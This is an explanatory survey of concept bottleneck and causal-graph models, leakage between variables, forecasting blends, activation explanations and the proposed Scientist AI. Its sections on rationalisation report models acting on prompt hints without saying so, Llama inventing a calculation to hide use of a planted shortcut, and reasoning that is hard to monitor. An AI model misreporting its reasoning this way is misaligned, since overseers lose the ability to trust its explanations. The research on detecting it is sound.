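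Galliamov and colleagues instead penalise the total information that the predicted variables contain about the input, while rewarding information about the target. They report much less leakage, and accuracy on birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7% in the model that passes on probabilities. However, the method rewards anything that predicts the target, including information that the labels don't describe, so it is better suited to removing irrelevant detail than to removing leakage that improves predictions. Almudévar and colleagues use a penalty that targets leakage more directly, because it applies to whatever a value contains beyond its own variable. Designers must choose the strength of either penalty, and a strong setting can greatly reduce accuracy.

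Another option is a side channel that exists only during training. Moreau and colleagues describe a text model, CT-CBM, that uses one so that the extra information doesn't have to go into the variables. Its designers remove the channel after training and lose whatever accuracy depended on it.

None of these methods stops information from passing through C2BM's weights, since they act on the variables or on how the final step learns from them. A designer could prevent this by using the same weights for every patient, or by computing them only from the parents' values. Chen and Zhao's circuit already uses the same probability tables for everyone. Computing the weights from the parents' values would still allow curved relationships, but two patients with the same named values would always get the same prediction, even when their notes differ in other ways.

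## What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

A model that predicts only from named variables can use only the information those variables contain. When a network computes the variables V from the input X and nothing else, the information that X carries about the target Y splits into two parts:

I(X; Y) = I(V; Y) + I(X; Y | V)

The last term is the information the input still provides about the target once the variables are known. It can't be negative, so the variables never contain more information about the target than the input does. If the term is zero, a bottleneck can in principle match any model that uses the whole input. A positive value means the variables omit some useful information.

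A group of smokers with bronchitis and no cancer might all have the same labelled values. Half are under 50 and have a 30% chance of breathlessness, while the older half have a 90% chance. Their notes give their ages, but the model has no variable for age, so a strict bottleneck has to assign all of them the same 60% chance. It predicts breathlessness for everyone and is right 60% of the time. A model that uses age predicts breathlessness only for the older patients and is right 80% of the time.

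Losing information doesn't always lower accuracy. If the younger patients had a 60% chance of being breathless, the best guess would be "breathless" for both age groups, so a model would be right 75% of the time with or without their ages. But the bottleneck model would give every patient a probability of 75%, when the correct figures are 60% for younger patients and 90% for older ones.

### When a bottleneck can help

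The bound applies to the best possible models. Real models learn from limited data, and a network that can use everything in the input may learn the wrong things from it.

Named variables can add knowledge that a small training set lacks. LaBo, the image classifier built from phrases written by GPT-3, beat a model trained directly on CLIP's image features when each class had one training image, but not when the models were trained on all the images.

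A bottleneck can also help when the training data contain a misleading correlation. Suppose a hospital's letterhead predicts breathlessness correctly for 90% of its patients, because the hospital takes the sickest ones. Bronchitis predicts it correctly for 75% of patients at every hospital. A network that relies on the letterhead will be more accurate at that hospital but may do no better than chance at another. A bottleneck with no variable for the hospital would be 75% accurate at both, provided that its value for bronchitis doesn't depend on the letterhead. That condition often fails, as in C2BM's test on coloured digits, where the encoder had learned to rely on colour.

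### Giving up accuracy to answer what-if questions

Designers may also leave out useful variables on purpose. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) prove in *From Black-box to Causal-box* that some what-if questions have a definite answer only if the model ignores certain variables, even when those variables would improve its predictions.

They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that give the same joint frequencies of the named variables, the images and the predictions also give the same answer. In their running example, a model rates faces as attractive or not, and the question is how it would have rated the person in a photo if she had smiled, or had not smiled.

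Opaque networks always fail this test. A photo depends on named variables such as "smiling" and on many unnamed factors. Suppose one network responds to the smile and another to an unnamed factor that always accompanies a smile, such as the mood behind it. They give the same rating to every photo, but if a smiling man had not smiled, only the first network's rating would have changed. Hwang and colleagues prove that such a conflict is possible for every causal graph and every choice of variables to change. Somebody with access to the network could test it on an edited photo, but would need to know what else would change along with the smile.

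Concept bottlenecks can also fail. Suppose that smiling raises the cheekbones, and that a model rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. In the data, 60% of smiling people and 30% of people who aren't smiling have high cheekbones. A photo shows a smiling man with high cheekbones. If he had not smiled, the rating would depend on whether his cheekbones would still have been high.

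The data are consistent with more than one answer. Whether a person's cheekbones look high when they smile may be unrelated to whether they look high otherwise, in which case the chance is 30%. Or perhaps 60% of people have a bone structure that shows high cheekbones whenever they smile and half the time when they don't. This produces the same frequencies, since half of 60% is 30%, but the man in the photo must have that bone structure, so his chance is 50%.

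The model's rule is fully readable in both cases, but we don't know how this man's face would change. Correcting a mistaken entry doesn't require knowing this. If someone entered "smiling" by mistake, changing the entry and leaving the cheekbones alone gives one definite rating. A graph bottleneck, however, would fit one equation for cheekbones and give one answer, even though another equation with a different answer might fit the data equally well.

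The solution is for the model to ignore cheekbones. If T is the set of variables the predictor uses and W the set that the question changes, the class is causally interpretable if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

ND(W) contains the variables that are not descendants of anything in W. The predictor may use the variables that the question changes and any others those changes can't affect. For the smiling question, it may use "smiling" and "gender" but not "high cheekbones".

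The chest clinic example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. In the four-variable version, a model given whether a patient has bronchitis and lung cancer can predict breathlessness correctly 85% of the time. Curing bronchitis affects neither smoking nor cancer, so predictions about a cure can still use all the model's variables. But both diseases are descendants of smoking, so predictions about what would have happened if the patient had never smoked may use only smoking, and accuracy falls to 62%.

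For several questions, the largest permitted set is the overlap of the sets permitted for each question. Hwang and colleagues prove that this set is unique. Adding questions can shrink it but never enlarge it, which is the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in their theorem. To find the set, a designer needs to know only the descendants of the variables that the questions change, not the whole causal graph.

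The test used 60,000 images of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar across the top. Whether the digit was high (5 to 9) or low affected whether the bar appeared. Models that used the bar gave wrong answers about the effect of changing the digit, while models without it gave correct ones. All the models were correct about the effect of changing the colour, which affects nothing else. The paper gives the accuracies only in a chart, but its formulas imply that a perfect classifier could reach 90% with all three variables, 85% without the bar and 69% with the digit alone.

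In a second test on celebrity faces, a model that used only "smiling" and "gender" consistently predicted that people would be rated more attractive if they smiled, while models that also used cheekbones often did not. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows the right answers for real faces, and a weighted sum of smiling and gender has to move every rating in the same direction when a smile is added.

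The guarantee covers only what the model would predict, which may differ from how people would react to the smile. The theorem also assumes that the value labelled "smiling" contains nothing else. Hwang and colleagues trained the variables and the final step together, which can let other information leak into that value. If the value is higher for people with high cheekbones, the predictor is still using cheekbones. A model that also feeds the image directly into the final step always fails the test.

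### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The standard test for concept bottlenecks is CUB, a collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues also used. Bottlenecks typically identify more than 70% of the species correctly, which is close to the accuracy of an ordinary network. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked whether the named variables can account for this accuracy.

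One annotator looked at each photograph and recorded which features were present. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on these records alone, and the best identified 37.5% of the species. A model limited to the same features could do better, because the annotators made mistakes and a yes or no can't express shades of colour, but 37.5% is far below 70%.

Koh and colleagues replaced those records with a majority vote for each species, and most bottlenecks train on the result. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same 112 values, even for features hidden in that photograph. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of the values, so a model with 95% accuracy on the species labels must be inferring many features from the species instead of detecting them in the photograph. Each species also has its own combination of values, so supplying all the "true" values identifies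 the species, which makes the large gains from corrections on this data set less impressive.

Saralajew and colleagues then measured how much of each model's accuracy they could reproduce from its named variables. They fitted a simple classifier to the variables' probabilities, and another to the same values rounded to yes or no. The table shows the percentage of species identified correctly.

| Model and training labels | Model's own prediction | From its probabilities | From rounded values |
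|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, labels for each photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, labels for each photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| CEM, labels for each species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, labels for each species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |

The first row is the clearest comparison of strict and leaky versions of one model. The CEM loses 15 points of accuracy without the extra content of its embeddings and another 13 when its values are rounded to yes or no, which leaves it close to the 37.5% that the annotators' records allow. With species labels, rounding barely lowers accuracy, because even yes-or-no values can identify the species.

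Another experiment limited how much of the photograph could affect each variable. All four models below learned from species labels, and a simple classifier then predicted the species from each model's variables.

| Area available to each variable | Variables correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
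| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the first model's accuracy therefore depends on evidence from outside a small patch. Some of that evidence is legitimate, since a bird's shape doesn't fit in a small patch. Changing the network may also have had other effects. Small patches also didn't guarantee that a variable used the right part of the bird. In the 33-pixel model, the strongest evidence for body variables was near the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head instead, which is a good clue to the species. With labels for each photograph, the strongest evidence was near the body 46% of the time.

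Training the variables and the final prediction together raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered the share of correct variables from 90% to 71%.

### Strict and leaky models compared

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) compared three strict bottlenecks, which pass on only yes-or-no values, with three that pass on richer ones. Two of the strict models are versions of SCBM, and the third, AR-CBM, predicts the variables one after another. Besides the birds, the comparison used PartImageNet, with 40 variables for 158 classes, and Pascal-Part, with 89 variables for 20 classes. The variables in both are parts of animals and objects.

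| Model | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM (strict) | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| SCBM, first version (strict) | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| SCBM, second version (strict) | 73% | 10% | 52% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| CEM | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Bottleneck with leakage penalty | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| Opaque network | 73% | 77% | 89% |

PartImageNet illustrates the information bound. Its variables include "quadruped head" and "fish fin", which can't separate one four-legged animal from another. A classifier given the true values of all 40 variables reached only about 12% accuracy, so the strict models, at 9% to 10%, did nearly as well as their variables allow. The other models scored 71% to 75% with the same labels, and their variables were 98% to 99% accurate. Roughly 60 points of their accuracy therefore came from information that the labels don't describe. The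 penalty that Almudévar and colleagues designed to reduce this leakage left most of it in place at the strength tested.

The losses on Pascal-Part have more than one cause. The two versions of SCBM use the same list of variables and predict them equally well, but one is 18 points more accurate than the other, so missing variables can't explain the difference. Alshami and colleagues note that strict models are often hard to train, so better training methods may reduce the measured loss in accuracy.

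On the bird data, making the bottleneck strict does not appear to reduce accuracy. Because these models were also trained on species labels, the result shows only that 112 yes-or-no values can encode 200 species.

### Checking a claim that no accuracy was lost

A bottleneck can match an opaque network because its variables contain everything that matters, or because other information gets past them. Accuracy alone doesn't show which is happening. On PartImageNet, the CEM is only two points behind the opaque network, but this doesn't prove that 40 body parts are enough to recognise 158 classes. C2BM was about as accurate as an opaque network even on Asia with "smoker" as its only variable besides the target, which suggests that other information got past the bottleneck.

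Reporting a leakage score beside the accuracy helps to tell them apart. In the CBM-Bench tests, the strict models had almost no leakage on any data set, while the others leaked more, especially on the two data sets of body parts. Training that put more weight on the variables reduced leakage on PartImageNet but didn't remove it.

The score can miss problems on the birds because it compares each predicted variable with its true value. With species labels, the species determines every true value, so each true value already carries about as much information as a yes-or-no variable can. A predicted yes-or-no variable can hardly carry more, even if the model works out "brown tail" entirely from the head. The score also doesn't detect side channels, which show up when someone changes the input while holding the named variables fixed.

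Researchers can check whether a bottleneck's labels account for its accuracy on the birds by training a classifier on the labels' true values for each case. In earlier tests, such classifiers scored 37.5% on the birds and 12% on PartImageNet. If a bottleneck scores far above the classifier, its labels probably don't account for its accuracy.

### Blending a graph with a language model's own forecast

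Forecasting involves the same choice between a strict graph and a more accurate mixture. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of future events, such as IBM launching a product called "Sovereign Core" by a given date. A language model extracts causal edges from dated documents, each with a label ("causes", "enables" or "prevents") and a strength between 0 and 1. CHAIN then looks for chains of edges that end at the event.

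A chain's score is the product of its edges' strengths, each reduced if the evidence is old or far from the event. Every "prevents" edge reverses the chain's direction, so a chain may count for or against the event. Within each direction, CHAIN combines the scores Φ with a formula called Noisy-OR:

p = 1 − (1 − Φ₁)(1 − Φ₂)(1 − Φ₃)…

This gives the chance that at least one chain holds, if the chains are independent. A further formula weighs the two directions against each other to give a single causal estimate. In the IBM case, CHAIN found 34 chains for the launch and five against, and the causal estimate was 0.99999. The language model's own estimate was 0.60. The final forecast gave the chains a weight of 0.6:

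0.6 × 0.99999 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.84

IBM did launch the product, so 0.84 was a better forecast than 0.60. But one correct outcome can't justify 0.99999, which depends heavily on the assumption that the chains are independent. Under that assumption, three chains that each score 0.3 give a combined 0.66, and 34 give 0.999995.

Liu and colleagues describe the chains as only approximately independent, and CHAIN discards a chain that shares too many edges with one it has already kept. But sharing even one edge can break the independence assumption. Suppose ten chains reach the event through the same final edge, which has a 0.3 chance of holding, and every earlier step is certain. The chains all hold or all fail together, so the true chance is 0.3, but Noisy-OR gives 0.97. If two of these chains have three edges each, they share only one of their five distinct edges, so a filter that allowed an overlap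 of up to half would keep both. The filter also doesn't detect when differently worded edges come from the same press release. And the strengths measure how well the text supports each edge, not the probability that the cause will produce the effect.

The two estimates in the blend aren't independent either, because the graph influences both. One comes from the graph's chains, and the language model produces the other after reading a summary of the same graph. Without the graph, the model's estimate for IBM was 0.35.

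A blend of this kind is no longer a bottleneck. Even if the chains had given a probability of 0, the same weights would have produced a forecast of 0.24, and nothing in the graph would explain it. If CHAIN finds no usable chains, the forecast is the language model's own. A reader who deletes a false edge can't work out the new forecast from the graph, because the deletion also changes the model's input text.

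The mixture forecasts better than the language model alone. With DeepSeek-V3, CHAIN was right on 75.6% of questions across four data sets, compared with 63.1% when the researchers asked the model directly. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 16.3 to 10.5 points. Adjusting the weight for each question contributed little to the accuracy. On seven of the eight data sets, using a fixed weight instead changed the score by only one question in 128.

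Liu and colleagues also tried a range of fixed weights. Giving the chains too much weight made the probabilities less accurate and less well calibrated, which suggests that a strict version that forecasts from the chains alone would do worse than the blend.

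## Whether the graph shows the reasoning behind the answer

Part of CHAIN's forecast came from outside its graph. A capable model can also choose an answer first and then fill in variables, values and edges that lead to it, which makes the graph a rationalisation.

How much a reader can rely on the graph depends on how the system uses it. The model may write a graph alongside its answer, in which case the answer doesn't have to depend on the graph. In a strict graph bottleneck, a separate final step computes the answer from the graph alone.

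Research on written reasoning gives good reason to doubt that a graph shows the reasoning behind an answer it merely accompanies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews this research. The answer often stayed the same when researchers cut a model's written steps short or put errors into them. Models also acted on misleading hints in the prompt without mentioning them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026) linked this ability to improvements in pretraining.

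### How judging a value can hide the reasoning

If the answer is computed only from the graph, the input can affect the answer only through the graph. But often one language model both chooses the variables and assigns their values, using the whole input.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The graph has one decisive variable, "overall creditworthiness", and a fixed rule approves any applicant with a value of at least 0.6. Two applicants have the same income, debts and payment record, but the model gives the first 0.7 and the second 0.5 because the second lives in a poor district. The rule approves the first and rejects the second, as the graph shows. None of the reasoning appears in the graph, because it all took place when the model assigned the values.

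Leakage scores can't detect this, because they compare a predicted value with the true one, and nobody has a true value for "overall creditworthiness". The label is also broad enough to cover the district, so the value doesn't clearly contain anything it shouldn't. If its training rewards correct final decisions, the model can learn to assign whatever value produces them, without being deceptive.

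Adding parents of creditworthiness to the graph, such as income and debts, helps only if a fixed equation computes creditworthiness from them. If the model still estimates creditworthiness from the whole application, the extra edges don't explain how it reached that estimate.

Narrower variables are easier to check. A clerk can compare "missed payments in the past two years" with the bank's records. But a model can also reach either decision by choosing which true facts to include. Suppose six facts are relevant, three of which each give a 0.75 chance of repayment and three a 0.25 chance. Under BIRD's formula, all six together give 0.50. The three favourable facts alone give

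0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.25³) = 0.96

and the three unfavourable ones give 0.04. Every value in both graphs is correct. BIRD guards against this by having the language model choose the factors before it sees the particular case.

### Right answers with incomplete graphs

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with their stated graphs in *CausaLab*, a simulated laboratory. Each task has a new, randomly generated causal graph of the properties of imaginary crystals, such as radiation, temperature and resonance frequency, so a model can't have memorised it. The model may see records of earlier crystals, experiment on one crystal, or both. It then predicts another crystal's frequency from that crystal's other properties. At each step it also writes down its current graph and an equation for frequency, and a program scores both against the true ones.

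The experiments differ slightly from do(V = v) because they change a property's baseline without cutting the property off from its parents. If temperature equals its baseline plus twice the radiation, setting the baseline to 50 when radiation is 10 gives a temperature of 70.

The table shows results for GPT-5.2 on graphs with six variables. The last column scores only the edges into frequency.

| Evidence available | Correct answers | Precision | Recall | F1, all edges | F1, edges into frequency |
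|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Up to 20 experiments | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 5 records and up to 20 experiments | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

From the records, GPT-5.2 found the direct causes of frequency and their coefficients, but it left out the edges between the other properties, which make up about two thirds of the graph's edges. The project's web page, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law the way a scientist*, sums up this first row as "The right number, the wrong graph," although the edges that GPT-5.2 did propose were correct.

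The prediction didn't require those edges. Suppose frequency is 10 + 3 × temperature. A crystal with a temperature of 40 then has a frequency of 130, whatever made it that warm. The missing edges matter for what-if questions. If each unit of radiation adds 2 to the temperature, raising radiation by 5 raises the frequency by 30. A graph without the edge from radiation to temperature would predict no change.

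The second row is better evidence of a gap between answers and stated graphs. With experiments but no records, GPT-5.2 answered 82% of the tasks correctly but scored only 0.38 on the edges into frequency. On graphs with four variables and up to three experiments, it answered every task correctly but scored 0.32 on those edges. A reader could not have derived most of these answers from the stated graphs. The model may have used reasoning that it didn't write down, or it may have left its graph blank or out of date in many runs. The published averages don't distinguish these possibilities.

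GPT-5.2's graphs were much more complete when it had five records and could choose experiments than when it had 20 records and no experiments. Recall rose from 0.32 to 0.78, while precision fell to 0.89 and accuracy to 80%. To test whether choosing the experiments mattered, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of informative ones. On four-variable graphs, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but the F1 score of its graphs fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model learns more about the graph from experiments it chooses itself. This conclusion is tentative because the drop in F1 is small and they ran each task only once.

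Other benchmarks show that experiments don't always help. At two difficulty levels in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed better graphs from observation alone than after experiments, possibly because it changed edge directions that had been correct. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) reports that agents usually reach the right conclusion when given the right evidence but are poor at running controlled experiments.

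In CausaLab, agents also stopped early, leaving about half of their experiments unused. At the end of successful runs, the agent's stated hypothesis matched 90.8% of the data it had collected, compared with 45.6% in failed runs. Having GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against its data raised accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%. This check can reveal that a graph is wrong, but not whether the model used the graph to reach its answer.

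### Recovering a graph from changes in the answers

Researchers can also try to infer a model's reasoning from how it responds to altered texts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues did this for their three diagnoses, for positive and negative film reviews, and for choices between two replies to a Reddit question. They collected the model's answers and prompted it for variables that distinguish those answers. A variable's value is the set of answers it supports, according to the model. In one patient's description, for example, "headache" might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza.

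The original texts contain too few combinations of values, so the model rewrites them. For example, if a patient's headache gets worse in the light, the model might have to weaken "sensitivity to light" as a sign of migraine without changing anything else. It could then write that the patient has had a strong headache since this morning. The program accepts the new text if the chosen variable has changed as intended and no more than one or two others have changed. Otherwise, it sends the model a description of the failure and requests another rewrite, up to five times. The model keeps rewriting accepted texts for 11 rounds, which produces a chain of counterfactuals, or altered versions of the original case.

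A discovery algorithm then builds a graph from the values and answers. It allows cycles, since a model's judgements may influence one another. The method also requires every effect of the text on the answer to pass through the named variables, so the graph can't show an effect that bypasses them.

The researchers had no true graph to compare against, so they tested how well each variable's parents predict it. For the diagnosis task, a simple classifier given the parents in Gemini 2 Flash's graph predicted the model's answer 67% of the time. Given sets of variables that left out at least one parent, it averaged 61%. Across the three models and three tasks, the parents' advantage was 2 to 8 percentage points. This is a fairly easy comparison, because many of the other sets contain only one or two variables.

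The way the method defines values brings back the problem with "overall creditworthiness". A model that has already chosen migraine as its answer could mark the headache, nausea and tiredness as supporting migraine. The values would then predict the answer because the model had based them on it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the same model judges the values, rewrites the texts and checks its own rewrites, so its errors can spread from one stage to the next. They suggest having people or other models check the work.

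### Reading variables from a model's activations

Another approach starts from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an encoder turns the activations into a short list of variables. A decoder, which is a language model, then answers questions about the original model using only that list. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer.

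They tested the system on Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder learned 32,768 variables and normally passes the 16 most active ones for each token (a word or part of a word) to the decoder. They trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, and the decoder learned to predict the next passage from these variables. An automatic procedure then named each variable based on the texts that activate it.

In one experiment, Llama had to find a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint more often than Llama did, and most often when the researchers removed the bottleneck and let the decoder read all the activations. With 16 variables, the decoder began to detect the hint only after the longest training run tested.

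Another experiment concerned why Llama refuses harmful requests. Llama usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active variables had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. This shows that Llama represents something related to the law, but not that fear of liability causes the refusal. The same description also includes full stops and references to future events, so the variable's meaning is unclear. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design an experiment that directly tests the reason for a refusal.

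The evidence is better for a common arithmetic mistake, in which Llama answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases, and date-related variables were among the most active in more than 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, which shows that those neurons help cause it.

The list has no edges, so it can show which variables are active but not how one leads to another. The bottleneck also limits only what the decoder can use to explain Llama, because Llama's own answer doesn't pass through the list.

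### Why rebuilding an activation does not prove the explanation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic replace the list with ordinary sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in a few short passages. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training reduces the squared distance between them:

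error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the share of variation that the rebuilt activations capture:

share explained = 1 − average error / average error when always guessing the mean

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 1.0 and the reconstructor gives 0.3, the share of the error removed is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method has produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the users as native Russian speakers, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. But the descriptions contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for recurring themes and confirming any finding by another method.

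Šekrst and Geld explain why a description can score well and still be false. Suppose the description is "This activation responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, so the second half could be wrong without raising the error. If the second half does affect the rebuilt activation, it improves the score whenever it moves that activation closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

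Training can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly rules out up and down. The average of left and right is still zero, so the reconstructor's best guess does not improve. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* to motivate a different training signal, which limited the growth of unsupported claims in their tests.

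Lek and colleagues also had a separate language model check the descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. When they trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

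These checks test claims about the source text, which a reader can verify by looking at it. Sood tested a claim about reasoning in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*. He asked two open models survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. He then used a simple classifier to recover facts from the descriptions, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The classifier scored at least 0.98 on which answer the model gave, at least 0.81 on the direction of the pressure where he could measure it, and only about 0.6 on whether the pressure had changed the answer.

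On questions from another data set, the third score was 0.83 to 0.92, but those questions covered only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped the classifier. Sood also added to each description a sentence stating whether the pressure had worked. The true sentence didn't help the reconstructor any more than the false one, so training did not reward the verbaliser for including it.

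A description may also contain a true claim that doesn't come from the activation, because the verbaliser is a language model and can guess. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges separately whether each claim is true and whether it is grounded in the activation.

### Telling an explanation from a rationalisation

One test is to change a value and see whether the answer changes to match. Šekrst and Geld describe how researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model had used "Texas" as an intermediate step.

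For a graph written beside a loan decision, the equivalent test is to change "missed payments" from three to none and have the model decide again. If the model still rejects the applicant and the graph contains no other grounds for rejection, the written graph probably didn't determine the decision. If it approves, the result is less clear, because the model may just be responding to new information. Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers edited a description to turn a reward into a penalty and used the difference to alter the model's activations. Claude's answers changed, but the model might have reacted as it would to a prompt announcing a penalty.

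In a strict bottleneck, the answer is designed to depend only on the graph's values, so the useful test is to change the input. If changing only the applicant's district lowers the value of "overall creditworthiness", the district is part of the reasoning that the graph doesn't show.

The test also has to involve running the model. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) fitted a graph to features inside GPT-2 and reported that removing its most connected features had large effects. But they calculated those effects from the fitted graph without running GPT-2 again, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 works as the graph indicates.

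A second test hides the input from the final step. The researcher gives a fresh copy of the model the variables, values and edges, but not the application or the first copy's decision. If the two copies agree on 95 of 100 applications, the graph contains enough information to account for nearly all the decisions. If they agree on only 60, the first copy probably used information that isn't in the graph. Lek and colleagues add a useful control for descriptions, replacing the original description with one from a closely related case that has a different answer. If the model's answer doesn't change, the description conveyed only the general topic. A graph with "overall creditworthiness" as its only variable could still pass both versions of the test, because the variable's value already contains the decision.

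That is why a different model should judge the values. It should receive the definition of each variable and the relevant evidence, but not the first model's values or decision. For "missed payments", the payment record is enough, and withholding the rest of the application prevents the district from affecting the value. "Overall creditworthiness" can't be judged from such limited evidence, so a designer would first have to split it into narrower variables. The two models may also share a bias, so people need to check some of the values.

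The second model needs testing too. Sood planted a word in every description of a case where pressure had changed the answer, and in no other descriptions. A language model acting as judge could have separated the two groups perfectly by noticing the word, but it didn't. Researchers should therefore test a judge on cases with a planted difference before relying on it.

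## Scientist AI: prediction through statements in natural language

In Scientist AI, a proposed system, any sentence that is true or false of the world can name a variable. Such a variable is called a statement-variable. For example, "the patient smokes", "this drug damages the liver" and "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" could all belong to the same causal graph. The graph bottlenecks described so far use only a limited list of variables that experts or a program draw up in advance.

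The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave the proposal a mathematical form.

They worry that current language models acquire goals that nobody chose, partly by imitating people and partly through training that rewards answers people like. They want a system that only estimates probabilities. Scientists could use it to compare theories, and it could also act as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's next action is to cause harm. Nobody can observe that harm in advance, so the guardrail needs reliable probabilities for statements that never appeared as facts in its training data. The design's safety therefore depends heavily on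 whether its labels mean what people expect.

### Recording who said what

Much of what people write is false, uncertain or not a claim at all. The first stage of Scientist AI, contextualisation, rewrites the training data as statements that are all true. It presents direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time.

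The Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. Bengio and colleagues would record only that the society stated this in 2025. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate statement-variable, whose probability the system has to estimate from all the other records. Recording who said what also covers text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because the statement "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" can be true.

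The boundary between statements recorded as facts and statements recorded as someone's claims is not yet clear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas Bengio and colleagues would record a published scientific theory as something a scientist claimed. A causal claim recorded as a fact fixes part of the graph, and later evidence can't overturn it. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve but don't supply a program that does it.

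### A probability for any statement

The second stage is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, written Q(y | x). For the sentence about rain in Montreal, LawZero gives 0.05 as an example of an output. The Predictor's training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is the prior, which gives the probabilities before the system has any data, and D_n is the set of n contextualised records.

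The prior covers a vast range of causal models. Each model gives every statement-variable a finite set of parents and a structural equation. Nobody could write out all the equations, so Bengio and colleagues treat a causal model as a program that produces the equation for any variable on request. Simpler models start with a higher probability. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, each extra bit of description halves the prior, so a model that needs ten more bits starts out 1,024 times less probable.

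Scientist AI would therefore average over many causal graphs instead of choosing one. Take the edge between smoking and bronchitis, which patient records alone can't orient. Suppose other evidence gives the direction from smoking to bronchitis a probability of 0.9. The graph with that direction predicts that 50% of patients would still smoke if everyone's bronchitis were cured, and the reversed graph predicts 36%, so the system's answer would be

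0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 36% = 48.6%

C2BM, by contrast, commits to one direction, and its answer gives no sign that the direction was in doubt.

These are probabilities of events, not of words. A language model might give "heart attack" a probability of 0.6 as the next words in a report and "myocardial infarction" 0.3, but both name the same event, and neither number is the probability that the patient had one. Assigning probabilities to statements also lets the system calculate the probability of a whole argument by multiplying together the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it.

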